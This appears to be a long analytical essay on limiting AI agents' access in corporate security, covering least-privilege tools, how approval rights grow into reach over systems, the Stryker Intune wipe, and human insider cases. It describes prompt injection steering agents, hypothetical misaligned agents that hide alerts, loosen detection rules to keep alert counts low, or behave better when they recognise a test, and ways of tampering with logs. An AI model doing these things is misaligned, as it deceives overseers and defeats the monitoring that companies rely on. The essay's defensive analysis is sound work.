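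Another reply is that an AI system could ask for access to a few rows of a database, finish the step, and ask again for the next one. Companies give people broader access partly because making 1,000 such requests would make their jobs unbearable, but this needn't be a problem for software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which an agent's permissions depend on its current task instead of its permanent identity.

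Current models often turn to more powerful tools sooner than this reply assumes. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

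Errors made the models more likely to choose overly powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Infrastructure work, probably the closest of the eight subject areas to security operations, had some of the highest rates of overly powerful tool choices. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose a more powerful tool than it needed in 46.4% of those tasks.

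Developers can make models less likely to use overly powerful tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and labelled each tool by how powerful it was. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, and adding an instruction to prefer narrow tools helped further. In the best case, the share of tasks a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, still only about half. Training may do more. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model trained to avoid unnecessary access also completed more of its tasks, reaching 99.27%, though according to the paper those tasks may have lacked variety.

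These experiments don't refute the argument from patience, because the models had the powerful tools from the start. If an impatient agent has to request a powerful tool, a person or another system can refuse. Whether access stays narrow then depends much less on the agent's restraint than on who or what decides on its requests.

A third commenter guesses that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of AI from no more than 20% of the access. Noyan's results are surprisingly close to that. Limits based on each department's role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access an agent with full access would have. Adding the small model's prediction for each task removed 84.4%, while 79% of tasks still got every permission they needed. But these were invented office tasks, and a share of tasks is not the same as a share of the benefit, since in security the tasks that fail might include responding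 to the year's only serious intrusion.

Valente and Zalewski propose a design that could keep large numbers of AI workers from overwhelming the limited supply of human reviewers. It keeps fixed rules as a minimum and adds an AI system that judges whether each action fits what the person or agent is supposed to be doing. To make these judgments, the system has to read personnel records, project assignments and activity on people's devices. It can also trigger measures that take away someone's access. The agents it supervises may need less access as a result, but the company has added another AI system with broad access.

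### Sorting alerts

Narrow access works fairly well for sorting alerts, because the agent only needs to read records and write its verdict in a ticket. Although nobody can predict which employee the next alert will concern, the kinds of record the agent will need are predictable, so the company can give it credentials that only read logs and update tickets. An instruction hidden in an email then can't make the agent isolate a laptop. This is security from outsiders in Shlegeris's sense, and it works here because the agent doesn't need an engineer's freedom to change things.

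The agent could also start with a week of Maria's sign-ins and request her laptop records only if the sign-ins looked suspicious. An automatic check would add little delay. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a security operations prototype whose language model took an average of 480 milliseconds to respond, while incidents develop over minutes. Splitting the job from the response work is also easy, and Bansal told SC Media that AI already helps make sense of large volumes of security data.

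Read access is harder to limit than write access. An intruder who tries one common password on 300 accounts leaves a single failed sign-in on each, and an agent that can see only one user's records will miss the pattern. A conventional detection rule could search all the accounts and pass the result to the agent, but it would find only patterns that someone had thought of. *AgentSOC* also checks possible attack routes against current data on the network's layout and on who holds which privileges. Read access to that data doesn't let an agent change anything, but it does reveal which accounts would be most useful to an intruder.

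### Responding to an intrusion

Shlegeris's argument is stronger when an agent has to stop an intruder. The agent might need to isolate any of the company's laptops or disable any of its accounts, and it can't know which until the attack is under way. Splitting these two tasks between separate agents helps only in part, because each agent would have fewer kinds of power but could still affect all 1,000 employees.

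Access for one incident at a time would limit that reach. An agent could receive permission to isolate only Maria's laptop. If the intruder then moved to a server, the agent would have to ask again, and waiting for a person to approve each request would give the intruder more time. An automatic approver would be faster, but it would need authority over every machine that an agent might ask about. The reach of an action also depends on which tool the agent chooses. *FORTIS* (2026) finds that models asked to act on several targets tend to choose a tool that covers many resources, even when they could use a narrower tool several times instead. For example, a model asked to isolate five laptops might isolate a whole department.

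How much of this power an agent needs to use without approval depends on how much harm a delay would cause. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a security agent that reads logs by itself and quarantines an inbox after a second AI system has checked the reasoning. It treats disconnecting a machine as irreversible and puts that step in its highest tier, which requires human approval. Microsoft's attack disruption acts without waiting for approval. Reconnecting a laptop afterwards is easy, but a company can't recover the orders it loses while a sales server is disconnected for an hour, so the right answer may differ between machines in the same company.

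Acting fast isn't always right, even during an attack. Bansal has found that the fix an agent recommends is not always the best one, and that staff often can't apply a good fix immediately because other systems depend on the machine. Fewer steps on a server may therefore need to happen within minutes than it first seems.

Changing who holds permissions isn't one of the urgent steps either. The analyst had to disable Maria's account that night, but could have waited another day to remove her from the payments group. Identity management requires someone to make such changes, but it rarely requires an AI agent to make them before a person has had time to review them.

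## How does power over access become power over other systems?

An AI agent that can only approve changes to other people's permissions can still affect the systems those permissions cover, though it looks less powerful than one that disables accounts or isolates laptops. A list of its own permissions might have a single line, such as "approve requests to join groups", and not show what members of those groups can do. The identity administrator in Maria's case, for example, had no permission to approve a payment but could have added an accomplice to the payments group.

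*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) names two properties of AI agents that a company can miss if it reviews permissions one at a time. Gatekeeping means an agent can approve or enable someone else's access to something sensitive that it can't access itself. Composition means an agent's operational reach (everything it can come to control) depends partly on what other agents can do and whether it can influence them.

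People's accounts have these properties too. Parisel notes that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that it is generally hard to work out whether an account could acquire a given right through a series of permitted changes. AI agents make this problem more pressing because a single agent may read a record, start a workflow, approve a request and hand work to another agent, and each step can look harmless by itself.

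*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives an example of composition from software development. An agent works in a closed-off environment with few permissions, but it can start the automated pipeline that tests and installs new code. The pipeline holds the credentials for the company's live systems, so the agent can affect those systems without holding their credentials. Goel tested a simple agent built on GPT-5.1 in a scenario where a pipeline script leaks secrets, and all ten runs ended in unsafe behaviour. Goel designed the scenario to expose this weakness, so the result shows that an agent can affect live systems this way, but not how often companies have the weakness.

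### Counting the systems within reach

Suppose a company runs 1,000 computer systems and has an AI agent approve requests to join 12 groups. The agent has no direct access to any of the systems. One group helps administrators who forget their passwords, and its members can reset the passwords of the administrators who run 900 of the systems. The other 11 groups give their members access to 60 of those 900 systems.

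We can draw this as a graph, in which an arrow means that whoever controls the thing on the left can gain control of the thing on the right:

```
agent → password-reset group → administrators → 900 systems
agent → 11 other groups → 60 systems (all among the 900)
```

The agent's direct reach is the number of systems it can use with its own permissions, which is 0. Its operational reach is the number of systems at the end of any route that starts from the agent. One route leads to 900 systems and the other leads to 60 of those same systems, so the agent's operational reach is 900.

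| Groups whose membership the agent approves | Operational reach |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The 11 other groups | 60 |
| Only the password-reset group | 900 |
| All 12 | 900 |

The number of permissions an agent holds is therefore a poor guide to its reach. If the company took away the agent's power over the 11 groups other than the password-reset group, the agent would lose 92% of its approvals but its reach would still be 900. Taking away only its power over the password-reset group would reduce its reach to 60.

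These figures apply only if an account that the agent can use or influence makes the request, because approving a request doesn't make the agent a member of the group. The agent might have a second account that is allowed to request membership, send messages to another agent that acts on them, or persuade an employee to apply. If it can't use or influence any account that could make a request, its operational reach is 0, although it can still approve a bad request by mistake.

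The arrows after the request also have conditions. If the administrators need a physical security key as well as a password to sign in, and members of the password-reset group can't replace that key, a new password won't give anyone access to the 900 systems. The agent can then reach only 60. A count like this is an upper limit, and a company can lower it by removing any arrow on the path.

The person making a request can also influence the agent. An employee who writes a false but convincing reason for joining the password-reset group might get the agent's approval, and so might an intruder who uses prompt injection. That person could then reach up to 900 systems, even if the agent has no unintended goals. To find out how much an employee's account can reach, the company also has to check which agents read what the employee writes.

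### Measuring influence between agents

Parisel instead measures composition using a tree of the organisation, with the whole company at the top, divisions and teams below it, and individual resources, such as files and servers, at the bottom. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest part of the company that contains both resources. If that part is *D* levels below the top, the basic distance is 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>. Two resources that share only the company are 1/2 apart, two in the same division are 1/8 apart, and each further shared level divides the distance by four.

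Parisel then multiplies this distance by a factor between 1 and 2, which depends on how sensitive the more sensitive resource is. In the paper's invented company, a wire-transfer system in finance and a software-release file in engineering both belong to the operations division. Their factor is 1.75, so the distance between them becomes 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

The next step is to draw arrows between agents. An arrow from one agent to another requires that the first can write to something the second reads, or that the two can exchange messages. Parisel assumes that messages allow influence in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task may receive an injected instruction in the reply. An arrow also requires the agents' powers to be at least a minimum distance apart, which the company chooses. For agents that share a resource, the distance is the greatest between anything the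 first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, it is the greatest between any action of one and any action of the other.

An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own actions plus the actions of every agent that it can reach by following the arrows. If *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to agent *V*, the effective autonomy of agent *U* is:

*E*(*U*) = the union of *A*(*V*) over *U* itself and every agent *V* that a path from *U* reaches

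Parisel handles gatekeeping separately. The company lists which approvals can grant access to which resources, and the method flags a pair of agents if one can approve the other's access and either can influence the other. Depending on which agent has the influence, the approver could get the other agent to use the access on the approver's behalf, or the other agent could distort the approver's decision.

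In Parisel's example of a distorted decision, one agent puts evidence in a queue, and another reads it and decides whether to release a resource to the first agent. The company limits the distance that a single agent's effective autonomy can span to 0.5, and each agent spans about 0.22. A company that checked only this limit would approve both, but the method flags them as a pair.

Parisel proves that the distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third resource, as the tree structure requires, and that lowering the threshold or adding agents to a flagged group never removes the flag. Parisel assumes that an agent gains all the powers of every agent it can influence, and describes this assumption as deliberately cautious. The results also depend on the company describing its resources and approvals correctly. Parisel has not tested the method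 on a real organisation. The method does not account for time, and it assigns no distance between reading a file and deleting it.

The measure may also miss some of the most important permissions in identity management, because it reflects where resources are placed in an organisation more than what they control. Suppose one agent approves membership of the password-reset group and a second agent is a member. If the company places the group and its request queue under the same IT team, the distance between the agents' powers could be too small for an arrow, even though the group provides a route to 900 systems. Counting the systems within reach avoids this problem but gives a payroll server and a meeting-room screen equal weight.

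### Control over the records and the response

Operational reach measures how much an account could come to control, but not how long its holder could keep that control before someone intervened. How long they could keep it depends partly on who controls the records and the response.

When someone joins the password-reset group, the identity provider records the change, and a detection rule might raise an alert. An agent that could both approve the request and turn off the rule could prevent the alert. An agent might also be able to hide the change without permission to alter rules or logs. If analysts rely on it to summarise the night's alerts, it could leave this one out, although the alert would still be in the log for anyone who looked.

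A company can copy its logs to a store that the agent can't change. The copy preserves events that the identity provider recorded, but it won't include events that someone prevented the provider from recording. Someone also has to read the copy in time to prevent damage.

Whoever controls the response can also decide who gets locked out. The analyst disabled Maria's account to stop an intruder, but an intruder with the analyst's permissions could disable the analyst's account instead. Staff would then have to recover their own access before they could protect anything else. Microsoft limits this risk with a separate role for disabling administrators' accounts, so an agent that can lock out ordinary employees can't automatically lock out the people who run the identity provider.

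Many companies also keep an emergency administrator account and store its credentials in a safe. But if the account belongs to the same identity provider, someone with the provider's most powerful role can delete it, leaving the stored credentials useless.

These two powers give the holder more time to use the access but don't add any systems to the 900, so they matter most for harm that takes a long time. An agent that changes permissions over several months would need the changes to go unnoticed, while an intruder who wants to wipe every laptop in one night might need only a few hours without interruption.

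### Microsoft's tiered administration model

Companies faced this problem long before they had AI agents. The established answer is the tiered administration model that Microsoft developed for Active Directory, the software that manages user accounts on many companies' Windows networks. The model groups accounts and machines by what they can control.

Tier 0, the highest tier, contains the servers that hold user accounts and everything that can control those servers. Tier 1 contains other servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains employees' computers. An account in a lower tier must not be able to control anything in a higher one. Administrators of a higher tier must also avoid signing in to lower-tier machines, where an intruder could capture their credentials.

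Suppose the technician had signed in to Maria's laptop with a Tier 0 account before removing the intruder's program. The program could have captured those credentials too, and the intruder could have gone from controlling one laptop to controlling every account in the company. The tiered model's rule about signing in is meant to prevent this, so an administrator who works on both laptops and the identity system needs a separate account for each.

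An account's tier depends on what it can control, not on its owner's job title. A helpdesk account that can reset a Tier 0 administrator's password belongs in Tier 0. Likewise, the approving agent belongs in the same tier as the administrators whose passwords the group can reset, and the company should protect the agent as carefully as it protects them. Alternatively, the company could take the password-reset group away from the agent, which would reduce the agent's reach to 60.

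Microsoft later replaced the model with the broader enterprise access model, which also covers cloud services. Tier 0 became part of a "control plane" that includes the systems that manage who has access to what. The principle is still that lower-level accounts should not be able to control the control plane.

Security products are hard to place in tiers. Companies want endpoint protection on every machine, including the servers that hold user accounts. If an analyst can use the endpoint protection to run scripts on those servers, the analyst's account belongs in Tier 0, and so does an AI agent with the same permission. Device-management software belongs there too if it controls the laptops that Tier 0 administrators work on. A company can use separate tools for each tier, but it then has more tools to maintain and may find it harder to follow an intruder across tiers.

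Prompt injection creates another difficulty for AI agents. Someone in Tier 2 has no permission to control a Tier 0 agent, but could still influence it by putting instructions in an email or ticket that it reads. To apply the tiers to agents, a company would have to limit what its most powerful agents read or what they can do after reading it.

The tiered model also offers little protection against an account that belongs in Tier 0. The model makes Tier 0 privileges harder for others to gain, but a misaligned agent that the company deliberately placed there already has them.

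### The attack on Stryker

In March 2026, attackers erased devices belonging to Stryker, an American medical technology company with about 56,000 employees, using the company's own management software. The software, Microsoft's Intune, lets administrators remotely wipe a lost or stolen laptop or phone. The attackers appear to have used this feature on devices that had not been lost or stolen.

Several sources support this account of how the attack worked. In response to the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to guard against misuse of legitimate device-management software, particularly Intune. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to its alert. Știrile ProTV's *Hackeri presupus iranieni au paralizat o mare companie din SUA*, a Romanian report based on NBC News, quotes Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos. He thought the attackers had reached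 the Intune console and triggered the wipe on some or all of the devices it managed.

How they got into Intune is less certain. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* repeats an unnamed source's claim to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator in Entra. That would be a clear case of power over access becoming power over other systems. But an Intune role doesn't normally allow someone to create a Global Administrator, so the account may have had other roles, or the story may be missing a step.

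The number of devices wiped is also uncertain, because neither Stryker nor CISA has published a figure. The attackers, Handala, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source said almost 80,000 devices were wiped within a few hours, while Cybersecurity Dive refers only to thousands. Handala had a reason to exaggerate, and the Justice Department has since accused Iran's intelligence ministry of using the group's website for psychological operations. Even by the lowest of these accounts, a single management system gave the attackers power over thousands of machines.

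The damage to Stryker's business was serious but temporary. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that many employees around the world couldn't work and had to go home. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it materially affected Stryker's earnings for the quarter. Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026) reported that by 10 April Stryker had restored its systems worldwide and expected no material effect on its full-year forecast.

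The attackers also interfered with the records. Stryker announced on 12 March that it had detected no malicious software. By 23 March, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it had found a file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. This concealment may have delayed the discovery, but Stryker has not confirmed that.

Staff may also have had trouble responding. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe its teams working to "regain access" and remove the intruder. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* collects online posts in which self-identified employees said they lost their sign-in codes when the attackers wiped their phones. If these unverified posts are accurate, the attack locked some people out of accounts that the attackers had never touched.

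The public accounts attribute the attack to people and don't mention an AI agent, so the attack isn't evidence of how an AI system would behave. It shows what anyone with enough control of Intune can do, including an AI agent with permission to wipe every device. CISA advises companies to limit what each administrator role can do and which devices it can act on, and to require a second administrator's approval for wipes. The attack was confined to one company, but a failure at a supplier of such software could affect many of its customers.

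### What power over access does not reach

In the invented example, the agent cannot reach 100 of the company's 1,000 systems, whatever it approves. Stryker had systems like this too. Its SurgiCount product ran in an isolated cloud environment with no connection to the corporate Microsoft systems, and its care.ai platform ran separately on Google's cloud. Stryker reports that both were unaffected.

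Systems that run on different clouds can still depend on the same identity service. Another Stryker product, Vocera Ease, ran on Amazon's cloud but used Entra to check who was signing in. It also escaped the attack, but an intruder with enough control over Entra might have been able to create an account for it or lock out its users. To know which systems are out of an intruder's reach, a company needs to check how people sign in to them as well as where they run.

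Stryker's assurances about its products come from the company itself, which revised parts of its account during the investigation. It first described the attack as contained within its Microsoft environment, but later acknowledged that the disruption had reached other parts of its corporate network. It published a letter from the outside investigators at Palo Alto Networks, who had found no evidence that the attackers had entered customers' systems.

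Keeping a machine off the network gives it stronger protection. Stryker's surgical robot, Mako, isn't connected to a network, so nobody could have wiped it through Intune. Staff can bring surgical plans to it on flash drives, which Stryker protects with encryption and a check that each plan is the expected one. Without these protections, someone who controlled the computer used to prepare the plans might be able to affect the robot through those files, without connecting to it.

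An offline backup protects data in a similar way. No account, whatever its permissions, can delete a copy on a disk in a cupboard. The company could lose all 900 systems and still rebuild them. But the copy is only as recent as the last time someone connected the disk, and it may contain changes that an intruder or a misaligned agent had already made. Backups are therefore more useful against a sudden wipe than against months of small alterations.

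Holding encryption keys separately protects secrets. Suppose a company encrypts its personnel files, and a different team keeps the key on a device that the identity provider doesn't control. Someone who takes over the file server can copy or delete the files but can't read them. The protection is weaker if employees can open the files through an ordinary application, because someone who takes over an employee's account can then read whatever the application decrypts for that employee.

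Physical controls can work even when every account is compromised. A mechanical valve can limit the pressure in a pipe whatever the software commands, and an ordinary lock can keep people out of a server room. But if the door has an electronic lock that gets its list of authorised staff from the identity provider, whoever controls the provider can open it.

An attacker can disrupt systems it does not control by disabling other systems they depend on. Stryker's products remained safe to use throughout the attack, but hospitals also depended on the company to make and ship personalised implants. Stryker reports that shipping delays postponed some operations planned for the week of 16 March.

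## What do human insiders show, and how far does the comparison hold?

Companies gave people broad access long before they had AI agents, and a few of those people used it to do damage. Their cases show fairly clearly what someone can do with such access, but are less useful for understanding why an AI system might misuse it. This matters because many defences against human insiders depend on the insiders' motives.

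### What counts as insider risk

Insider risk is the risk that someone trusted with access will cause harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition covers anyone who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the country's security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces this and similar American definitions to two conditions: the insider has authorised access, and does something that can cause damage. An employee who emails the payroll file to the wrong address meets both.

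An AI agent can easily meet these conditions too. The agent that locks Maria out on the morning of her talk has authorised access and does harm with it, and so does an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email. Neither needs goals of its own, so calling AI an insider risk in this sense is not very controversial. Insiders who do harm deliberately can also choose their moment and hide what they have done, and it is harder to say whether an AI system can resemble them.

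Official programmes may not cover AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the American rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", because their drafters had only people in mind.

### A study of 49 acts of sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The incidents took place between 1996 and 2002 in American organisations that provided services such as banking, telecommunications and public health. In each case, the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. The study left out cases in which the main motive was money or theft.

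Of the saboteurs, 86% had technical jobs, and system administrators were the largest group. Employers gave 57% of them administrator access when they hired them, and hired another 33% as privileged users.

Only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked, and 59% no longer worked for the organisation. In 26% of the cases, the employer had failed to disable a former worker's access. In another 31%, the insider got in even though the employer had disabled their access. A third of the saboteurs used someone else's user name and password, and a fifth used an account they had created without permission.

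An administrator at a defence manufacturer moved the company's production software onto a single server, intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes, and planted a program that deleted the software after the company fired him. The company put its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Closing his account on the day he left couldn't have prevented this, because he had already prepared everything. Many of the other incidents were far smaller, and 42% of the organisations reported losses of $20,000 or less.

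These figures cover only saboteurs who were caught. Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and warn that these may not be representative because organisations often keep such incidents quiet. An insider who altered records slowly and left on good terms would probably not appear. The study's focus on sabotage also affects the results, since people who sabotage computer systems are likely to have technical jobs.

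The figures also can't be used to work out how often people with administrator access turn against their employers, because the study didn't count the administrators who never harmed anyone. The 57% amounts to about 28 people. If the organisations in these sectors employed 28,000 administrators, one in 1,000 became a known saboteur, but if they employed 2.8 million, it was one in 100,000. The study is good evidence that known saboteurs usually had privileged access at some point, but it isn't evidence that privileged access makes sabotage likely. A list of incidents involving AI agents would have the same gap unless someone also counted the agents that caused no trouble.

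### Childs, Snowden and the Akhter brothers

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department. Pistillo and colleagues use him as an example of an insider with legitimate access. He had administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

An administrator can do harm this way without gaining any further access or breaking anything. A network can keep carrying traffic while only one person can change its settings, so there may be no outage to warn anyone. Keeney and colleagues describe a similar case in which a lead developer kept the only copy of an important program's source code and wiped it from his laptop after a demotion. The organisation took several months to recover the code from him and couldn't update the program in the meantime. A company that let an AI agent become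 the only administrator of its sign-in rules would depend on the agent in the same way, and would need the emergency account in the safe to regain control.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. His case shows how much harm read access can do, from an organisation's point of view, if the reader can also take copies away. He didn't have to disable an account or delete a file, and the NSA couldn't undo the disclosure by revoking his access. An AI agent that reads an organisation's logs and personnel records therefore poses some insider risk even if it can't change anything.

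Many people think Snowden was right. Insider risk measures the danger to the organisation that granted the access, so it doesn't show whether the insider acted wrongly. This also applies to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the misaligned actions that could harm an organisation, although some whistleblowing benefits the public.

The most recent of the three cases involves the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who worked for a contractor that supplied software and services to more than 45 US government agencies. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* describes two misuses of access. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through a government website the contractor maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the database and passed it on. The contractor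 fired both men on a video call on 18 February, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal conviction. They then deleted about 96 databases of government information.

They could do this because the company had closed only one of their accounts. According to Information Age's *Double trouble*, Sohaib lost his network access during the call while Muneeb kept his. Muneeb blocked others from changing databases, deleted the databases and destroyed logs. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb had begun within six minutes and also asked an AI chatbot how to clear system logs. Information Age reports that the deletions took 56 minutes, while the Justice Department refers to several hours.

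Prosecutors charged the brothers in 2025. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* records that Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sims reports that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw the plea. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing a firearm.

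The company had stopped trusting Muneeb before he deleted anything, but his account still worked. The same can happen with an AI agent. A security team that notices an agent behaving oddly has to know every account and key it uses, because disabling all but one may not be enough to stop it. The password lookup is harder to prevent, because Sohaib made it while the company still trusted him.

### Replacing administrators with software

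In August 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced a plan to replace most of its system administrators with automation. This would leave fewer people able to leak files, and the software moving files between servers would have no political motive to give them to a journalist.

But such a plan only moves trust from people to software. The software needs enough of the administrators' permissions to do their work. People still have to write, update and fix it, and each of them may be able to affect more machines than one of the old administrators could. A company that replaces ten administrators with one automated system and two engineers has fewer insiders, but either engineer might be able to do the damage that previously required all ten administrators.

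Engineers can read the instructions in conventional automation and see what the software will do, but when a language model chooses the steps, they can't be sure how it will act on the instructions they gave it. Replacing an administrator with an AI agent therefore brings back some of the uncertainty that the NSA's plan was supposed to reduce.

### The case for treating AI systems as insiders

In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that organisations should think about AI systems partly as they think about staff. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways" and suggest replacing "person" with "entity".

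Martin and Mercer base their argument on a list of ways in which human insiders differ, most of which also apply to AI systems. Insiders differ in how much access they have and how well they hide. Some act for themselves and others for an outsider, such as a hostile state. Martin and Mercer consider insiders directed by a capable outsider the most dangerous. An attacker who uses prompt injection to direct a company's AI agent is in roughly the same position as a foreign intelligence service that has recruited an employee. An AI system could also gain access over time, as Maria did, for instance by telling a manager that it can't finish its work without another permission.

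Martin and Mercer are less certain about how well AI insiders could hide. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, they predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. In the later article they say only that an AI insider "might be even harder to detect". They give plausible reasons, such as its speed and the chance that its training data included every known insider case, but these don't show that any deployed system has hidden its activity from the organisation using it.

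Pistillo and colleagues go further in a June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. They argue that AI models can cause the same leaks, thefts and sabotage because they now have privileged access and can use it against their organisation's wishes. As an example of such access, they cite the US military's AI platform, which has more than 1.3 million users and lets staff build agents that work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. They also cite reports that the NSA uses AI models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

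The memorandum relies mainly on laboratory experiments for evidence that models would misuse such access, and it acknowledges that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to real work. Its opening summary compares the risks from AI models and people, but its conclusion describes the models themselves as indistinguishable from human personnel, which the argument doesn't support. The recommendations favour the kind of testing that Apollo does, so Apollo has some interest in the conclusion.

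"Functionally indistinguishable" is reasonable as a claim about harm, since a deleted database is equally lost whether Muneeb Akhter or an AI agent deleted it. But an organisation also wants to know how likely the harm is and what would prevent it, and the differences between people and AI systems matter for both questions.

### Motive

In the American study of saboteurs, Keeney and colleagues found that a particular event or series of events, most often dismissal, triggered 92% of the incidents. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. Martin and Mercer observe that AI systems don't act on grievances against their managers. If that remains true, AI agents lack the most common motive among known saboteurs.

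Companies also lose some warning signs when the insider is an AI agent. Before the attacks, 80% of the saboteurs had worried someone with their behaviour, for example by arguing with colleagues or missing work. In 31% of the cases, someone else, usually a colleague, knew something about the insider's plans or actions. An AI agent doesn't miss work or complain to colleagues, and Martin and Mercer think it is even harder to know what to look for in an AI system than in a person. The study's advice to set up grievance procedures doesn't help with AI agents either.

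A misaligned agent could do harm without a grievance. The agent at Maria's company loosens the detection rules to keep its count of open alerts low, not to take revenge. Martin and Mercer caution that a language model's misleading answers don't show an intention to deceive, because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. This distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for security. A chess program can set a trap without being conscious, and its opponent still has to avoid it. Martin and Mercer seem to accept this in practice, since they count harmful behaviour as a form of intentionality even if nobody designed it or asked for it.

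### Deterrence

Shlegeris notes that a company can threaten an employee with dismissal and prosecution. An AI agent has no salary to lose and can't go to prison. Martin and Mercer suggest aiming deterrence at the outsiders who might try to manipulate the agent.

The loss of deterrence may be smaller than it sounds, at least for saboteurs like those in the study. Keeney and colleagues report that 85% of them didn't consider how severe the consequences might be, and both Akhters had been to prison for earlier computer crimes. But the study includes only people who committed sabotage, so it can't show how many angry administrators were deterred by the thought of prison.

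A company can still shut an agent down or have its developer retrain it. Whether this discourages harm depends on the agent's goals. If shutdown would stop it from achieving them, the threat could make it behave well or hide bad behaviour more carefully. People also respond to threats in both ways, but companies have long experience with staff and very little with AI agents.

### Vetting and repeated testing

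Before hiring someone for a sensitive job, an employer can check their identity, criminal record and work history, but these checks can fail. Sims reports that the Akhters' employer ran extensive background checks and still missed their 2015 convictions. Vetting also can't catch a person who turns against the organisation later, which Martin and Mercer say describes most known insiders.

An AI model has no criminal record to check. Martin and Mercer suggest treating its model card, the document in which the developer describes the model and its test results, as a kind of CV. Like a CV, it comes from the side being vetted. The customer learns about the model mostly from the company selling it and can't interview the people who graded its answers during training. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, which is a little like a vetted employee sending a relative to work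 in their place. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may not get the same scrutiny as the original.

The clearest advantage of AI systems over human insiders is that they can be tested repeatedly. Martin and Mercer describe language models as "endlessly patient" and note that automated tests run very quickly. An employer can't repeatedly fire the same administrator to see whether he ever deletes a database, but it can run an AI agent through 3,000 simulated incidents, starting each one afresh.

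Such a test can put an upper limit on how often the agent does harm. Suppose the agent does something harmful in a fraction *p* of incidents, independently each time. The chance that it passes *n* tests without doing harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it passes them all, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, the value at which this chance is 5%. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 1,000 incidents a day could stay within that limit and still do something harmful daily, so a company would need many more tests before giving it powerful permissions.

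The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Tests will miss a harmful action that occurs only when a certain administrator is on holiday, unless someone includes that condition. If the agent can recognise a test and behaves better during it, running the test another million times adds almost no evidence about how it behaves in real work. Job applicants can also behave better in an interview than at work, but employers know this and rarely treat an interview as proof of future conduct.

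### Copies, speed and memory

Agents built on the same model are less independent of one another than human staff are, which weakens any safeguard that relies on a second opinion. If each approver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going along with a harmful request, the chance that two independent approvers both do so is 1 in a million. Two copies of the same model will often approve the same harmful request, so the chance that both do so could be close to 1 in 1,000. Giving the copies different instructions or different evidence may help, but each pair would have to be tested to find out how much.

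Some problems are also easier to fix when they occur in copies of an AI system. If investigators find that one copy follows instructions planted in log entries, they have good reason to check the rest for the same weakness, and a single correction may work for all of them. They would learn little about other human administrators from finding that one takes bribes.

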